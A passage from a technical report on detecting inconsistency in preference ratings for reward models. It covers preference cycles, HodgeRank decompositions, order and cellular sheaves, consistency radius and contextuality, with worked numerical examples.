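When many raters judge each pair, any two who disagree about A and B produce opposing arrows, which already form a cycle. The raw judgments of a large group therefore nearly always fail the test. The usual remedy is to draw one arrow per pair, in the direction of the majority. A reward can then match every majority only under the transitivity condition from the first section, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this holds whatever formula connects rewards to choices. But this method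 treats a majority of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, so a few votes can create or remove a cycle.

It is tempting to check only sets of three answers. That is enough if raters compared every pair. Take the shortest cycle and suppose it has more than three answers. Two of them that are not neighbours in the cycle also have an arrow between them, and whichever way it points, it completes a shorter cycle. For data with one verdict on every pair, the number of cyclic triangles among n answers is

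n(n² − 1)/24 − (sum of d²)/8,

where d is an answer's wins minus its losses. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, take this count from work by Kendall and Babington Smith in 1940. For example, let A beat B and C, let B beat C and D, let C beat D, and let D beat A. The values of d are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the formula gives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The two cyclic triangles are A, B, D and A, C, D.

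Checking triples can miss a cycle when some pairs were never compared. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and a fifth answer E beats all four. Nobody compared A with C or B with D, so every complete triangle includes E and has a consistent order with E on top. The deletion procedure detects the cycle because it removes E and then cannot remove any of the other four.

### Tracing a conflict to particular raters

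Sargsyan's order sheaf is designed to show which raters are in conflict, which a cycle among the answers doesn't show. It has a point for each source, such as a rater or a guideline, and each point carries that source's ranking of the answers it covers. A line joins two sources if they share answers and the analyst expects them to agree. The count of clashes from the previous section is the number of lines that join sources with different rankings of their shared answers.

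For the rankings A > B > C, B > C > D and C > D > A, the count is 1. The first two raters both put B above C, and the last two both put C above D, but the first puts A above C while the third puts C above A. The program can report that pair by name.

The merge step is still needed when the count is zero, because a common ranking may not exist, as with the three raters at the start of the report. The merged point holds every ranking of the combined answers that reproduces all the original rankings. If the arrows of the original rankings together form a cycle, the merged point is empty.

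Merging raters can also make the count misleading. Suppose three raters rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Each pair of raters disagrees, so the count is 3. If the first two raters are merged, their arrows form a cycle, so the merged point is empty. It has no ranking to compare with the third rater's, so the count drops to 0. An analyst who merges raters to simplify a dataset has to check for empty points, or the merge will appear to have resolved the conflict.

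The computation is fast. With five sources, Sargsyan's cycle search took 0.53 milliseconds for six answers and 1.08 milliseconds for twelve. Trying every possible order was quicker for six answers, at 0.20 milliseconds, but took 13.6 milliseconds for eight and, by Sargsyan's extrapolation, would take about 161 seconds for twelve. In a simulated committee of 50 voters and eight alternatives, comparing all 179 linked pairs of voters took 0.15 milliseconds and revealed 174 conflicts.

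Sargsyan acknowledges that the count is only the number of failed checks, not a cohomological invariant, which is a quantity topologists compute to measure obstructions to gluing. Sargsyan concedes that for this purpose "the sheaf vocabulary really is dispensable". The experiments use constructed or randomly generated rankings, with no judgments from real people or models. In one experiment, three simulated voters gradually came to share the same underlying ranking, with a little random variation, and the average count fell from 2.52 to 0.88. About 42 percent of the runs still contained a conflict at the end, because an exact test inevitably picks up small errors.

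The most serious limitation is that the analyst decides which sources have to agree. Suppose four raters rank three answers at random. Any two of them agree with probability 1/6, so each link between two raters has a 5/6 chance of a conflict. The expected number of conflicts is 3.3 if the analyst links the raters in a ring, which has four links, and 5 if the analyst links all six pairs. The chance that all four raters agree is about 0.46 percent either way. Conflict counts from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the analyst chose the links by the same rule.

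### From judgments to scores

HodgeRank, introduced by Jiang et al. (2011), uses the strength of each preference as well as its direction. Its input is an edge flow, which assigns a signed number to each compared pair. The paper gives four ways to calculate these numbers. Suppose four raters score answers A and B on a five-point scale, and their scores (A first) are 5 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 2, and 2 and 4.

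| Way of measuring A over B | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score difference | (4 + 1 + 2 − 2)/4 | 1.25 |
| Average logarithm of the score ratio | (ln 5 + ln 1.5 + ln 2 − ln 2)/4 | 0.50 |
| Share preferring A minus share preferring B | 3/4 − 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Log-odds | ln 3 | 1.10 |

Using log-odds rather than differences in shares can change the result of the test. In an earlier example, A beat B in 3/4 of judgments and B beat C in 2/3, so the Bradley-Terry model predicted that A would beat C in 6/7. If raters match that prediction, the log-odds around the triangle sum to zero (ln 3 + ln 2 − ln 6 = 0), but the differences in shares sum to 0.12 (0.50 + 0.33 − 0.71). Log-odds are therefore the better measure for testing whether a Bradley-Terry reward fits, although they are infinite for any pair on which the raters are unanimous.

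The next step is to fit scores. Write Y(i, j) for the flow from i to j and w(i, j) for the number of judgments on that pair. HodgeRank picks the scores r that make

sum of w(i, j) × (Y(i, j) − [r(i) − r(j)])²

as small as possible, counting each compared pair once. This is ordinary weighted least squares, and a computer solves it as a set of linear equations. If raters compared every pair equally often, an answer's score is simply the sum of its margins over the other answers, divided by the number of answers. That gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards points for position.

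At the best fit, the total weighted residual flowing into each answer equals the total flowing out, so the residual flow consists entirely of cycles. Its size measures how much of the data the scores fail to explain.

In a loop of four answers, for example, raters might prefer A to B by 2, B to C by 1 and C to D by 1, and be evenly split between D and A. Nobody compares A with C or B with D, and each compared pair has the same number of judgments.

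| Pair | Data | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Differences between scores cancel around any loop, so the whole total of 4 must be in the cyclic part. The cyclic part must also balance at each answer, so it is the same on all four pairs, which makes it 1 on each. Subtracting it from the data leaves 1, 0, 0 and −1, which are the differences produced by a score of 1 for A and 0 for B, C and D. The two parts are perpendicular (their pair-by-pair products add up to zero), so their squared sizes add up to that of the data. By this measure, two-thirds of the data is cyclic.

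That rules out an exact fit by a single reward, but not by a population of rewards. If the numbers are log-odds, the shares of judgments around the loop are 88, 73, 73 and 50 percent. They add up to 2.84, under the limit of 3 for a loop of four, so some mixture of consistent raters reproduces them. The 2/3 triangle from the first section is an even clearer case, because its flow is entirely cyclic and a population still fits it.

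### Curl and harmonic parts

HodgeRank splits the cyclic part into a curl part and a harmonic part. When raters have compared all three pairs among three answers, the curl of that triangle is the sum of the flow around it. The curl part is a sum of circulations around such triangles. The harmonic part is the remainder, which balances at every answer and has zero curl on every triangle.

The loop of four answers has no triangles, so its cyclic part is entirely harmonic. Lim (2015) warns in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* that a flow of 2 along each side of a square has a curl of 0, not 8, because curl is measured on triangles and the square has none. No scores fit this flow, because the four score differences around the square must add up to 0, but the flows add up to 8.

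The harmonic part is the exact numerical counterpart of judgments that agree locally but do not glue into a single set of scores. Here each compared pair and each triangle is a context. If the curl on a triangle is zero, three scores reproduce its margins, and they are unique up to a constant added to all three. Contexts that share a pair of answers then give that pair the same gap, so they agree locally. Jiang and colleagues show that a flow with zero curl everywhere is the sum of a score part and a harmonic part. For locally consistent data, a single set of scores therefore exists exactly when the harmonic part is zero, and the size of the harmonic part is the distance from the data to the nearest set of scores.

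The comparisons in the loop of four cannot be combined into one consistent set of scores, although no single comparison causes the failure. If A has a score of 0, then B must have −2, C must have −3 and D must have −4. But raters are evenly split between D and A, so A must also have −4, which contradicts its starting score of 0.

Suppose raters now also compare A with C and prefer A by 1, as the fitted scores predict. This splits the loop into two triangles. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and going from A to C to D and back to A gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The fitted scores don't change, and the residual is still 1 on each of the original four pairs, with 0 on the new one. But the residual is now all curl, whereas before it was harmonic. If the raters had preferred A to C by some other margin x, the two curls would have been 3 − x and 1 + x. These add up to 4 for any x,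 so no answer to the new question could have made both triangles consistent.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in the curl part rather than the harmonic part, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of widely separated ones can be trusted. For example, gourmets might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is at best a rule of thumb. When raters have compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero whatever their answers, so its absence is no evidence that the coarse ranking is sound. It is safer to check which triangles have large curls and how far apart their items are in the ranking.

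### The dimension of the first cohomology

Topological software often reports a whole number called the dimension of the first cohomology, H¹. This is the number of independent loops in the comparison graph that triangles do not fill in. It equals the loop count from the previous section, m − n + c, minus the number of independent triangle conditions. The judgments don't appear in this formula, so the dimension doesn't measure how inconsistent they are, though people easily mistake it for such a measure.

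For the loop of four answers, the dimension is 4 − 4 + 1 − 0 = 1. It would still be 1 if the margins were 2, 1, 1 and −4, which fit a set of scores perfectly. For three answers with all pairs compared, the dimension is 3 − 3 + 1 − 1 = 0, even if everyone's preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. So a higher dimension does not mean that a dataset is more inconsistent.

The dimension also depends on which triangles the analyst fills in. HodgeRank normally fills in every triangle for which raters compared all three pairs. Sargsyan points out that leaving a single cyclic triangle unfilled raises the dimension from 0 to 1 and changes the same flow from curl to harmonic. The choice of model can also affect the dimension. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) assigns a preference to every pair of items,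 including pairs that nobody compared. Every loop is then a combination of triangles, so only the score and curl parts remain.

Jiang and colleagues mention a variant that fills in only the triangles whose curl is below some limit. The dimension then does depend on the judgments, but it also depends on the limit, so an analyst would have to try a range of limits. In the ordinary version, a dimension above zero means only that harmonic inconsistency is possible. Measuring how much there is requires computing the harmonic part itself.

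### Six films on Netflix

Jiang and colleagues tried HodgeRank on ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition, covering about 17,000 films, 480,000 customers and 74 months. The average rating of some films drifted over time, so an overall average could favour a film rated mostly in months when customers gave higher scores. From the 25 films that had ratings in every month, the researchers picked six with noticeable drift. They compared two films using only the ratings of customers who had rated both in the same month.

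All three reported versions of the flow rank *Interview with the Vampire*, *Dune* and *The Waterboy* fourth, fifth and sixth, but they differ in the top three.

| Flow | First | Second | Third | Cyclic share of the squared size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score differences | *Shakespeare in Love* | *Witness* | *October Sky* | 0.77 |
| Score ratios | *Witness* | *Shakespeare in Love* | *October Sky* | 1.15 |
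| Shares preferring each film | *Shakespeare in Love* | *October Sky* | *Witness* | 0.30 |

The 1.15 figure must be a mistake, because the residual of a least-squares fit can't be larger than the data. The other two figures still differ a great deal, even though the ratings came from the same customers. Customers had compared all 15 pairs, so the residual has no harmonic part and is entirely curl.

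The paper favors the version based on shares because its cyclic share is lowest, and says its ranking predicts a film-review website's order better than the plain average ratings do. That ranking differs from the website's order on three of the 15 pairs, while the average ratings differ on four. But the ranking from score differences differs on only two, despite its cyclic share of 0.77. Six films are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this result is a reason not to choose a flow just because it leaves the smallest residual.

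To locate the inconsistency, Jiang and colleagues divided the curl on each triangle by three times the fitted gap between two of its films. An absolute value above 1 means that the average circulation is larger than the gap. Only two triangles exceeded 1, with values of 3.6 and 4.1, and both contain *Witness* and *October Sky*. They conclude that the order of these two films can't be trusted. That is reasonable, but the values are large mostly because the gap is so small. The two films' fitted scores differ by only 0.004 with either score differences or shares, so a value of 4.1 corresponds to a curl of about 0.05, and even a very slight cycle makes their order uncertain.

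### Finding the comparison at fault

In Sargsyan's comparison, the order sheaf identifies pairs of sources whose rankings clash, while the HodgeRank residual identifies pairs of items whose margins don't fit the scores. Pooling everyone's comparisons into one flow discards who made them, so three groups with conflicting tastes can look the same as one group of confused people. A developer who suspects a careless rater or a badly worded guideline would start with the order sheaf. The residual is more useful for deciding which answers to compare again.

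But in sparse data, the residual may only show which loop is inconsistent, not which comparison in it is wrong. In the loop of four answers, the residual is 1 on every pair. Perhaps the true scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the only error is the even split between D and A, where A should have won by 4. The four comparisons can't distinguish this from an error on another pair or a small error on every pair.

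More comparisons can resolve this. Suppose raters also compare A with C and B with D, and both margins match the true scores. The triangles A, B, C and B, C, D then have zero curl, while the two triangles containing both A and D each have a curl of magnitude 4. The new residuals have magnitude 2 on the faulty pair, 1 on four other pairs and 0 between B and C. Jiang and colleagues also describe a fit that minimizes the absolute values of the residuals instead of their squares, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. Here it would recover the true scores and put the entire error of 4 on the faulty pair. With only the original four comparisons, this fit also has many equally good solutions.

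### Whether to turn rankings into numbers

Sargsyan objects that HodgeRank converts rankings into numbers, which can obscure the information in the rankings. The order sheaf gives the same result under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. A HodgeRank residual depends on the scale, and someone has to decide how large a residual counts as a conflict.

The objection is strongest when each judgment records only a winner, so that every margin is 1 or −1. No scores can then match a ranking of three answers, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A should be 2 above C, but the recorded margin is 1. Luo and Liu calculate in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) that a perfectly transitive triangle of this kind leaves 1/9 of the squared flow in the cyclic part. For a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of n answers, the share is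 (n − 2)/(3n), which rises to 27 percent for ten answers and approaches a third for long lists.

The fitted scores can even reverse a preference that nobody disputes. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, while ten raters prefer B to C, ten prefer C to D and ten prefer A to D. The ranking A > B > C > D satisfies all 31 judgments. But with margins of 1 and weights equal to the number of raters, HodgeRank scores B 0.54 above A. The judgments made by ten raters each imply that B is 2 above D, by way of C, while A is only 1 above D. The single judgment that A is better than B has too little weight to outweigh them.

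*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tests how often something similar happens when HodgeRank runs on arrows that all have a weight of 1. It checks whether the fitted ranking keeps the order within each group of options whose preferences are complete and consistent among themselves. HodgeRank kept the order of every such group in 96.5 percent of all possible graphs with four options, but in only 32.6 percent of a sample of graphs with ten. These graphs are far messier than most real preferences, so the percentages don't show how often HodgeRank fails to keep the order in practice. The essay also considers choosing the ranking that changes the fewest arrows, but this method can also reverse a consistent group and is much harder to compute.

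The fit also depends on how the languages are weighted. Luo and Liu fitted one score per model to 2,684 votes on eight models of the LLaMA family in Chatbot Arena, keeping each pair's results separate by language. The scores explained 79.8 percent of the squared flow when languages with more votes counted for more, but 49.0 percent when every language had equal weight. The unexplained flow includes disagreements between languages about the same pair of models, as well as cycles among three or more models.

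Jiang and colleagues argue that discarding numerical ratings wastes information. A viewer who gives two films 5 stars and 1 star has expressed a much stronger preference than one who gives them 3 and 2, but arrows that show only which film is preferred record both the same way. They also distinguish intransitivity, a cycle in the order of preference, from inconsistency, a failure of the margins to add up. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 5 for A over C contain no directed cycle, but they are inconsistent, with a curl of −3. A developer who only needs to pick the best answer can ignore this inconsistency, but it matters when training a reward model because the size of the gaps affects training. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds the distinction into the reward model by adding a Bradley-Terry score to a separate term for cyclic preferences.

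Both tests are easy to run on the same data, and a disagreement between them can suggest its cause. If the majority arrows contain no cycle but the residual is large, the likely causes are the choice of scale or gaps that don't add up, and refitting with log-odds may remove much of the residual. If there is a cycle but the residual is small, the cycle probably runs through pairs that are almost tied, and a few more judgments on those pairs may break it.

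## Testing contexts that use different scales or criteria

HodgeRank treats a margin of 1 as the same amount in every context, which is often wrong. One panel of raters may mark generously and another strictly, and a third may score only safety. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a language model judge's verdict on the same content can also change when only the requested output format changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that the scores a model gives to single answers don't always match its choices between two answers. An analyst therefore has to convert judgments to a common form before comparing them, and the conversions may be inconsistent with one another.

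### Converting judgments before comparing them

A cellular sheaf describes such conversions with linear algebra. Hansen and Ghrist (2018), in *Toward a Spectral Theory of Cellular Sheaves*, define it for shapes of any dimension, but a graph is enough here. Each context is a point, and a line joins two contexts that the analyst can compare. Each point has a vector space of the context's possible scores, and each line has a vector space of the quantities on which its two contexts should agree. A restriction map is a matrix that converts a context's scores into those quantities.

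Suppose panel 1 scores an answer for helpfulness and for safety, panel 2 gives one overall score, and panel 3 scores only safety. If the guideline for overall scores weights helpfulness at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, the map from panel 1 to its overlap with panel 2 is the row (0.6, 0.4). The map from panel 1 to its overlap with panel 3 is (0, 1), which keeps only safety. Panels 2 and 3 have no comparable scores, so no line joins them.

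The coboundary δ converts both contexts' scores on each overlap and takes the difference. If panel 1 gives 8 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, these convert to an overall score of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. If panel 2 gives 7.4 overall and panel 3 gives 5 for safety, the coboundary is 7.4 − 6.8 = 0.6 on panel 1's overlap with panel 2 and 5 − 5 = 0 on its overlap with panel 3.

If the coboundary of the scores is zero everywhere, the scores form a global section, in the looser sense that requires only agreement on overlaps. H⁰ is the space of all global sections. Its dimension is the number of scores one can choose freely, which is 2 here because panel 1's two scores determine all the others.

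### Three panels whose conversions don't fit

Suppose panels X, Y and Z each give every answer a single score. To calibrate them, a developer has each pair of panels score some of the same answers. X and Y give matching scores, and so do Y and Z, but X's scores are 1.2 times Z's on the answers those two share. This could happen if X and Z shared mostly medical answers, which Z scores more strictly than X does.

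Any two panels can be reconciled. For instance, a 6 from X matches a 5 from Z. But all three together can't be reconciled with nonzero scores. If X gives 6, then Y must give 6, so Z must give 6, and so X must give 7.2. X's score would have to equal 1.2 times itself, so the only global section assigns zero to every panel.

Writing x, y and z for the scores, the coboundary consists of y − x, z − y and x − 1.2z. The sum of their squares measures the total disagreement:

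(y − x)² + (z − y)² + (x − 1.2z)².

The sheaf Laplacian, L = δᵀδ, is the matrix of this sum. Its diagonal contains the coefficients of x², y² and z², and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product such as xy.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Y | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Z | −1.2 | −1 | 2.44 |

The smallest eigenvalue of L is the least total disagreement possible for scores whose squares add up to 1. It is zero exactly when a nonzero global section exists. Here it is about 0.004, and the other two eigenvalues are about 3.0 and 3.5. The most nearly consistent scores are in the proportions 5.3, 5.0 and 4.7, with a gap of about 0.3 on every overlap, which would be easy to miss on a ten-point scale.

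Hansen and Ghrist show with two contexts that different conversions can produce the same Laplacian, so the coboundary, which shows which overlaps have gaps, is worth keeping too.

Conversion factors can differ from 1 and still be consistent. If Y's scores are twice X's, Z's are half of Y's, and X's equal Z's, the factors multiply to 1, and scores of 3, 6 and 3 for X, Y and Z are a global section. A panel's choice of units doesn't affect whether the loop is consistent. If X doubled all its scores, the factor into X would double and the factor out of X would halve, leaving the product unchanged. But the eigenvalue would change, so eigenvalues are comparable only between analyses that use the same units.

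The next table keeps two of the factors at 1 and varies the third.

| Third factor | Dimension of H⁰ | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.0010 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 0.0039 |
| 1.50 | 0 | 0.0198 |

Factors estimated from real ratings almost never multiply to exactly 1, so H⁰ alone will nearly always indicate a failure. Robinson criticizes this kind of test in *Practical Systems Modeling in Categories using Sheaves* because it studies a model without data and does not tolerate noise. The eigenvalue changes gradually with the size of the mismatch, but it also depends on the length of the loop. The same 20 percent mismatch spread over ten panels gives an eigenvalue of only about 0.0003.

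Linear maps also assume that a score of zero means the same thing in every context. If the conversions include a constant, converting a score of x around the loop might give 1.2x − 1. A score of 5 would stay 5, but a score of 10 would become 11. Testing only an answer that scores 5 would miss the problem, so the analyst should test good and bad answers as well.

### How a wrong conversion can hide a cycle

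Sometimes an analyst has only the gaps on overlaps and wants to know whether any scores could have produced them. H¹ is the space of possible gaps, with two sets of gaps counted as the same if some scores account for the difference between them. Its dimension is the number of independent conditions that the gaps must satisfy. For a graph,

dimension of H¹ = dimension of H⁰ + numbers on overlaps − numbers in contexts.

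When all three factors are 1, the formula gives 1 + 3 − 3 = 1 condition, the usual one that the gaps add up to zero around the loop. With the factor of 1.2, it gives 0 + 3 − 3 = 0, so there is no condition to test.

Suppose Y scores 1 above X, Z scores 1 above Y, and X scores 1 above Z's converted score. With equal scales, these gaps would form a cycle that no scores could satisfy. With the factor of 1.2, scores of −17, −16 and −15 for X, Y and Z satisfy all three, because −17 − 1.2 × (−15) = 1. These scores are far outside a ten-point scale, but a program that reports only the dimension of H¹ would not reveal that. A wrong conversion factor can therefore hide a cycle as well as create an inconsistency.

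Motta, Mambelli and Rozza (2026), in *Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility*, prove the general version for three agents who communicate in pairs. If one map multiplies values by any number except 0 or 1 and the others leave them unchanged, the dimension of H¹ drops from one to zero. They also measured how well agents can judge whether a loop is consistent after one round of pairwise communication. The best possible pairwise system was right on 88.80 percent of 15,625 inputs, only one more input than it would get right by always giving the more common answer.

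### People who express one opinion in different ways

Hansen and Ghrist (2020), in *Opinion Dynamics on Discourse Sheaves*, use cellular sheaves to model conversation. Each person has a private vector of opinions, with positive numbers for approval and negative ones for disapproval. Each pair of acquaintances has its own topics of discussion, and the restriction maps describe how each person expresses private opinions on those topics. Two people might discuss having lunch at a pub known for its sandwiches. If one cares about sandwiches and the other about the pub's distance, they can agree or disagree about going there without sharing a private topic.

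In another example, two people like a politician and two don't. The two who dislike the politician politely pretend otherwise to the others but are frank with each other. The opinions expressed in each conversation agree, so the four people's opinions form a global section even though they privately disagree. Likewise, a coboundary of zero in preference data shows that the raters' converted reports agree, but not that the raters have the same values.

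To model how opinions change, Hansen and Ghrist let everyone continually adjust their private opinions to reduce disagreement with their neighbours. The equation is

dx/dt = −αLx,

where x now contains everyone's opinions and α > 0 sets the speed. They prove that the opinions converge to the global section nearest to the starting point, or to zero if there is no other global section.

If the three panels start with scores of 4, 6 and 8 and all the factors are 1, the scores converge to 6. If one factor is 1.2, the scores eventually reach zero, but most of the disagreement disappears quickly first, leaving scores of about 6.3, 5.9 and 5.5. These then shrink together at less than 1/700 of the rate at which the disagreement disappeared, so a program that stops too early will report what looks like a consensus.

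Scores don't shrink to zero if the analyst holds a trusted panel's score fixed. Hansen and Ghrist show that the other scores then settle where the total squared disagreement is smallest. With X fixed at 6, Y settles at 5.63 and Z at 5.26. This compromise is usable, but it depends on the developer having chosen the right panel to trust.

### Measuring disagreement with the consistency radius

Ratings usually can't be expected to agree exactly. In *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces*, Robinson (2020) uses the consistency radius to measure how far data are from exact agreement. The radius is the largest distance between the value recorded on an overlap and the value obtained by restricting a context's data to that overlap. If an overlap has no recorded value, the analyst picks one that makes the radius as small as possible. The method requires only continuous restriction maps and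 a distance between values, so the data need not be vectors.

Suppose all three panels score an answer 6. They agree exactly on two overlaps. On the third, X's score is 6 and Z's converted score is 7.2. The best value for that overlap is 6.6, halfway between them, so the radius is 0.6.

Robinson proves that small changes in the data or the maps change the radius only slightly. If no map stretches distances by more than a factor of K, every global section differs from the data somewhere by at least the radius divided by 1 + K, which here is 0.6/2.2, or about 0.27. The actual difference is much larger, because the only global section is zero and every panel gave a 6. A small radius therefore doesn't guarantee that a global section is nearby.

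One bad judgment can also make the radius large. Robinson's local consistency radius helps to locate such judgments by measuring each part of the data separately. Suppose four panels using the same scale score an answer 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 8.0. All four scores are within 1.0 of a common value, 7.0, but the first three are within 0.1 of 6.1. For tolerances between 0.1 and 0.9, the largest consistent groups are the first three panels and the fourth alone. Once the tolerance passes 1.0, all four belong to one group. Robinson calls this sequence of groups the consistency filtration. It shows that the fourth panel remains separate from the others over a wide range of tolerances, but not whether that panel is wrong.

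When panels score two criteria, each pair of panels can be within a set tolerance of a common point even if no single point is within that tolerance of all the panels. Suppose three panels' helpfulness and safety scores, plotted as points, form a triangle with sides of 1. Any two panels are within 0.5 of the midpoint between them, but the point that best fits all three is 0.58 from each.

Dietz and Robinson (2026), in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, also use the radius for estimation. They show that fitting a line by ordinary least squares is a case of choosing unknown values to minimize a consistency radius, if the radius sums squared distances instead of taking the largest distance. HodgeRank's fit has the same form. They also attach a p-value to the radius. In their example, which uses a pair of images from a person's two eyes, a low p-value means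 that a single scene is unlikely to have produced both. To apply this test to ratings, an analyst would replace the scene with one underlying score per answer and would need a model of the raters' random errors.

### Whether the fault lies in the values or the conversions

The main objection to all these tests is that the analyst chooses the restriction maps. An inconsistency may come from a bad conversion rather than from the raters' values, and the analyst can remove a real disagreement by choosing a convenient conversion.

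Hansen and Ghrist prove a theorem that shows the second danger. They hold everyone's opinions fixed and let people adjust the maps that turn their opinions into what they express. The maps converge to the nearest ones under which the expressed opinions agree, whatever the underlying opinions are. Suppose two people hold opinions of −4 and 1 and at first express them honestly. The first ends up multiplying their opinion by about −0.18 and the second by about 0.71, so both express about 0.71. Hansen and Ghrist call this "learning to lie". Agreement under maps chosen after seeing the data is therefore no evidence of consistency. *PAGR* (2026), which uses sheaves to check the material a language model retrieves, includes the design principle "Consistency is not truth" for a similar reason.

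Small conversion errors can create an inconsistency among the three panels. Hansen and Ghrist show that the smallest eigenvalue is a lower limit on the total squared change in the maps needed to produce a nonzero global section. Here the limit is 0.0039, and changing each of the six maps by about 3 percent is enough to produce such a section. Unless the developer knows the conversions more precisely than that, the mismatch is weak evidence about the panels' values.

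The most direct reply to the objection is to calibrate on shared items, but the result depends on how the analyst estimates the conversion factors. Suppose panels X, Y and Z use identical scales, their scores are equally spread out, and the correlation between any two panels is 0.9. Regressing Y's scores on X's, Z's on Y's, and X's on Z's gives three factors of 0.9. Their product is 0.73 instead of 1, even though the panels differ only by random error. Using the ratio of two panels' standard deviations avoids this bias. But if all three panels score the same set of answers, these ratios multiply to exactly 1, so the analyst has to look for inconsistency in the scores of other answers.

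If each pair of panels has its own shared answers, the loop check can fail, but sampling error accumulates around the loop. When each factor has an independent standard error of 5 percent, the product's standard error is about 9 percent, so a 20 percent mismatch is only about two standard errors. More shared answers would reduce this error but cost more to collect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that having human experts make the 19,500 judgments in its consistency checks would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

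Developers can also learn the maps from one part of the data, freeze them and test the rest. Motta and colleagues likewise require the analyst to fix the model of a task before evaluating behaviour on it. Freezing the maps prevents developers from adjusting them until the test gives the desired result. But if Z consistently values safety less than X does, a flexible map will learn that difference as a conversion and work just as well on the held-out answers. *SEAM* (2026), which combines local scientific models, accepts learned maps only while they remain interpretable. For ratings, developers should at least have to explain a map that reverses a scale or ignores a criterion.

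One conversion per pair of judges may also be too crude. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models agree fairly well on whether an answer is a refusal but much less on cultural sensitivity, and that agreement varies by language. A separate conversion for each criterion and language would fit better, but the added flexibility would also make it easier to mistake real disagreements for differences in scale.

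Whichever maps the analyst chooses, the report should include results for reasonable alternatives. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, show how much the choice can matter, though they studied differences in wording rather than value judgments. They used a sheaf Laplacian to study how a language model's internal activations differ between paraphrases. They then used the results to change the model's style and checked whether its answers still contained the right fact. For Llama-2-7B, 12.1 percent of answers did with one method of learning the maps and 31.0 percent with another. They report the full set of combinations rather than only the best one for each model.

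None of these replies distinguishes a strict marker from a rater who really thinks less of the answers, because both may give the same scores. Comparing only the order of the answers, as the order sheaf does, avoids part of this problem. If X scores answer A above answer B for safety and Z scores B above A, and the reversal persists when the panels score the answers again, a difference of scale alone does not explain it.

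## Testing whether any population of raters could have produced the ratings

The conversions in the previous section try to reconcile raters who differ. The next test sets no limit on how much raters can differ. Some may be strict and others generous, and they may disagree about every answer. The data fail the test only if no mixture of raters, each with a fixed mark for every answer, could have produced them.

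### Ratings as a table of probabilities

Abramsky and Brandenburger describe an experiment by its measurements, their possible outcomes and its contexts. For ratings, the measurements are the answers, the outcomes are the marks a rater can give, and the contexts are the groups of answers that a rater sees at once. For each context, the analyst estimates the probability of every combination of marks from the share of raters who gave it.

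Suppose one language model produced answers a1 and a2 to a prompt, and another produced b1 and b2. Each rater sees one answer from each model and marks each answer as acceptable or not. The table gives the percentage of raters who chose each combination of marks.

| Context | Both accepted | Only the a answer | Only the b answer | Neither | Marks match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and b1 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 85 |
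| a1 and b2 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 85 |
| a2 and b1 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 85 |
| a2 and b2 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Raters accept every answer half the time, whichever answer appears beside it. The data therefore have marginal agreement, and comparing acceptance rates alone would reveal no problem. This section assumes marginal agreement throughout, and the next section deals with ratings that lack it.

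A pattern like this could arise if a2 and b2 contradict each other on some fact, while the two answers in each of the other pairs seem to make the same claim. Raters who are unsure of the fact would accept both answers or reject both in the first three contexts, but in the fourth they would notice the contradiction and accept only one.

### What counts as a population

Each of the four answers can get one of two marks, so there are 16 ways to give every answer a fixed mark. We can think of each way as a type of rater. A global section is a probability distribution over these 16 types that reproduces all four rows of the table. If no such distribution exists, the data are contextual.

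The table is therefore non-contextual exactly when a population of raters with fixed marks could reproduce it. Given a global section, we could recruit raters of each type in the right proportions, show each a pair at random, and obtain the table. Conversely, if such raters produced the table, the proportions of each type give a global section. Both directions require every context to draw on the same population, which is why random assignment matters.

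Real raters make random errors, but these alone cannot explain ratings that no population of raters with fixed marks could produce. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that raters with independent errors can produce exactly the same set of tables as raters with fixed marks. Suppose that in every context a rater accepts a1 with probability 0.9 and, independently, b1 with probability 0.6. This rater is equivalent to a mixture of four fixed types: 54 percent accept both, 36 percent accept only a1, 6 percent accept only b1 and 4 percent accept neither. The same construction works for any number of answers.

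Raters' moods can also vary, as long as each mood is equally common in every context. If a good mood makes a rater more generous to all the answers, the analyst can count the rater in a good mood and the rater in a bad mood as two types. The equivalence does exclude a rater whose opinion of a1 depends on whether b1 or b2 is beside it.

### Why the ratings exceed the limit

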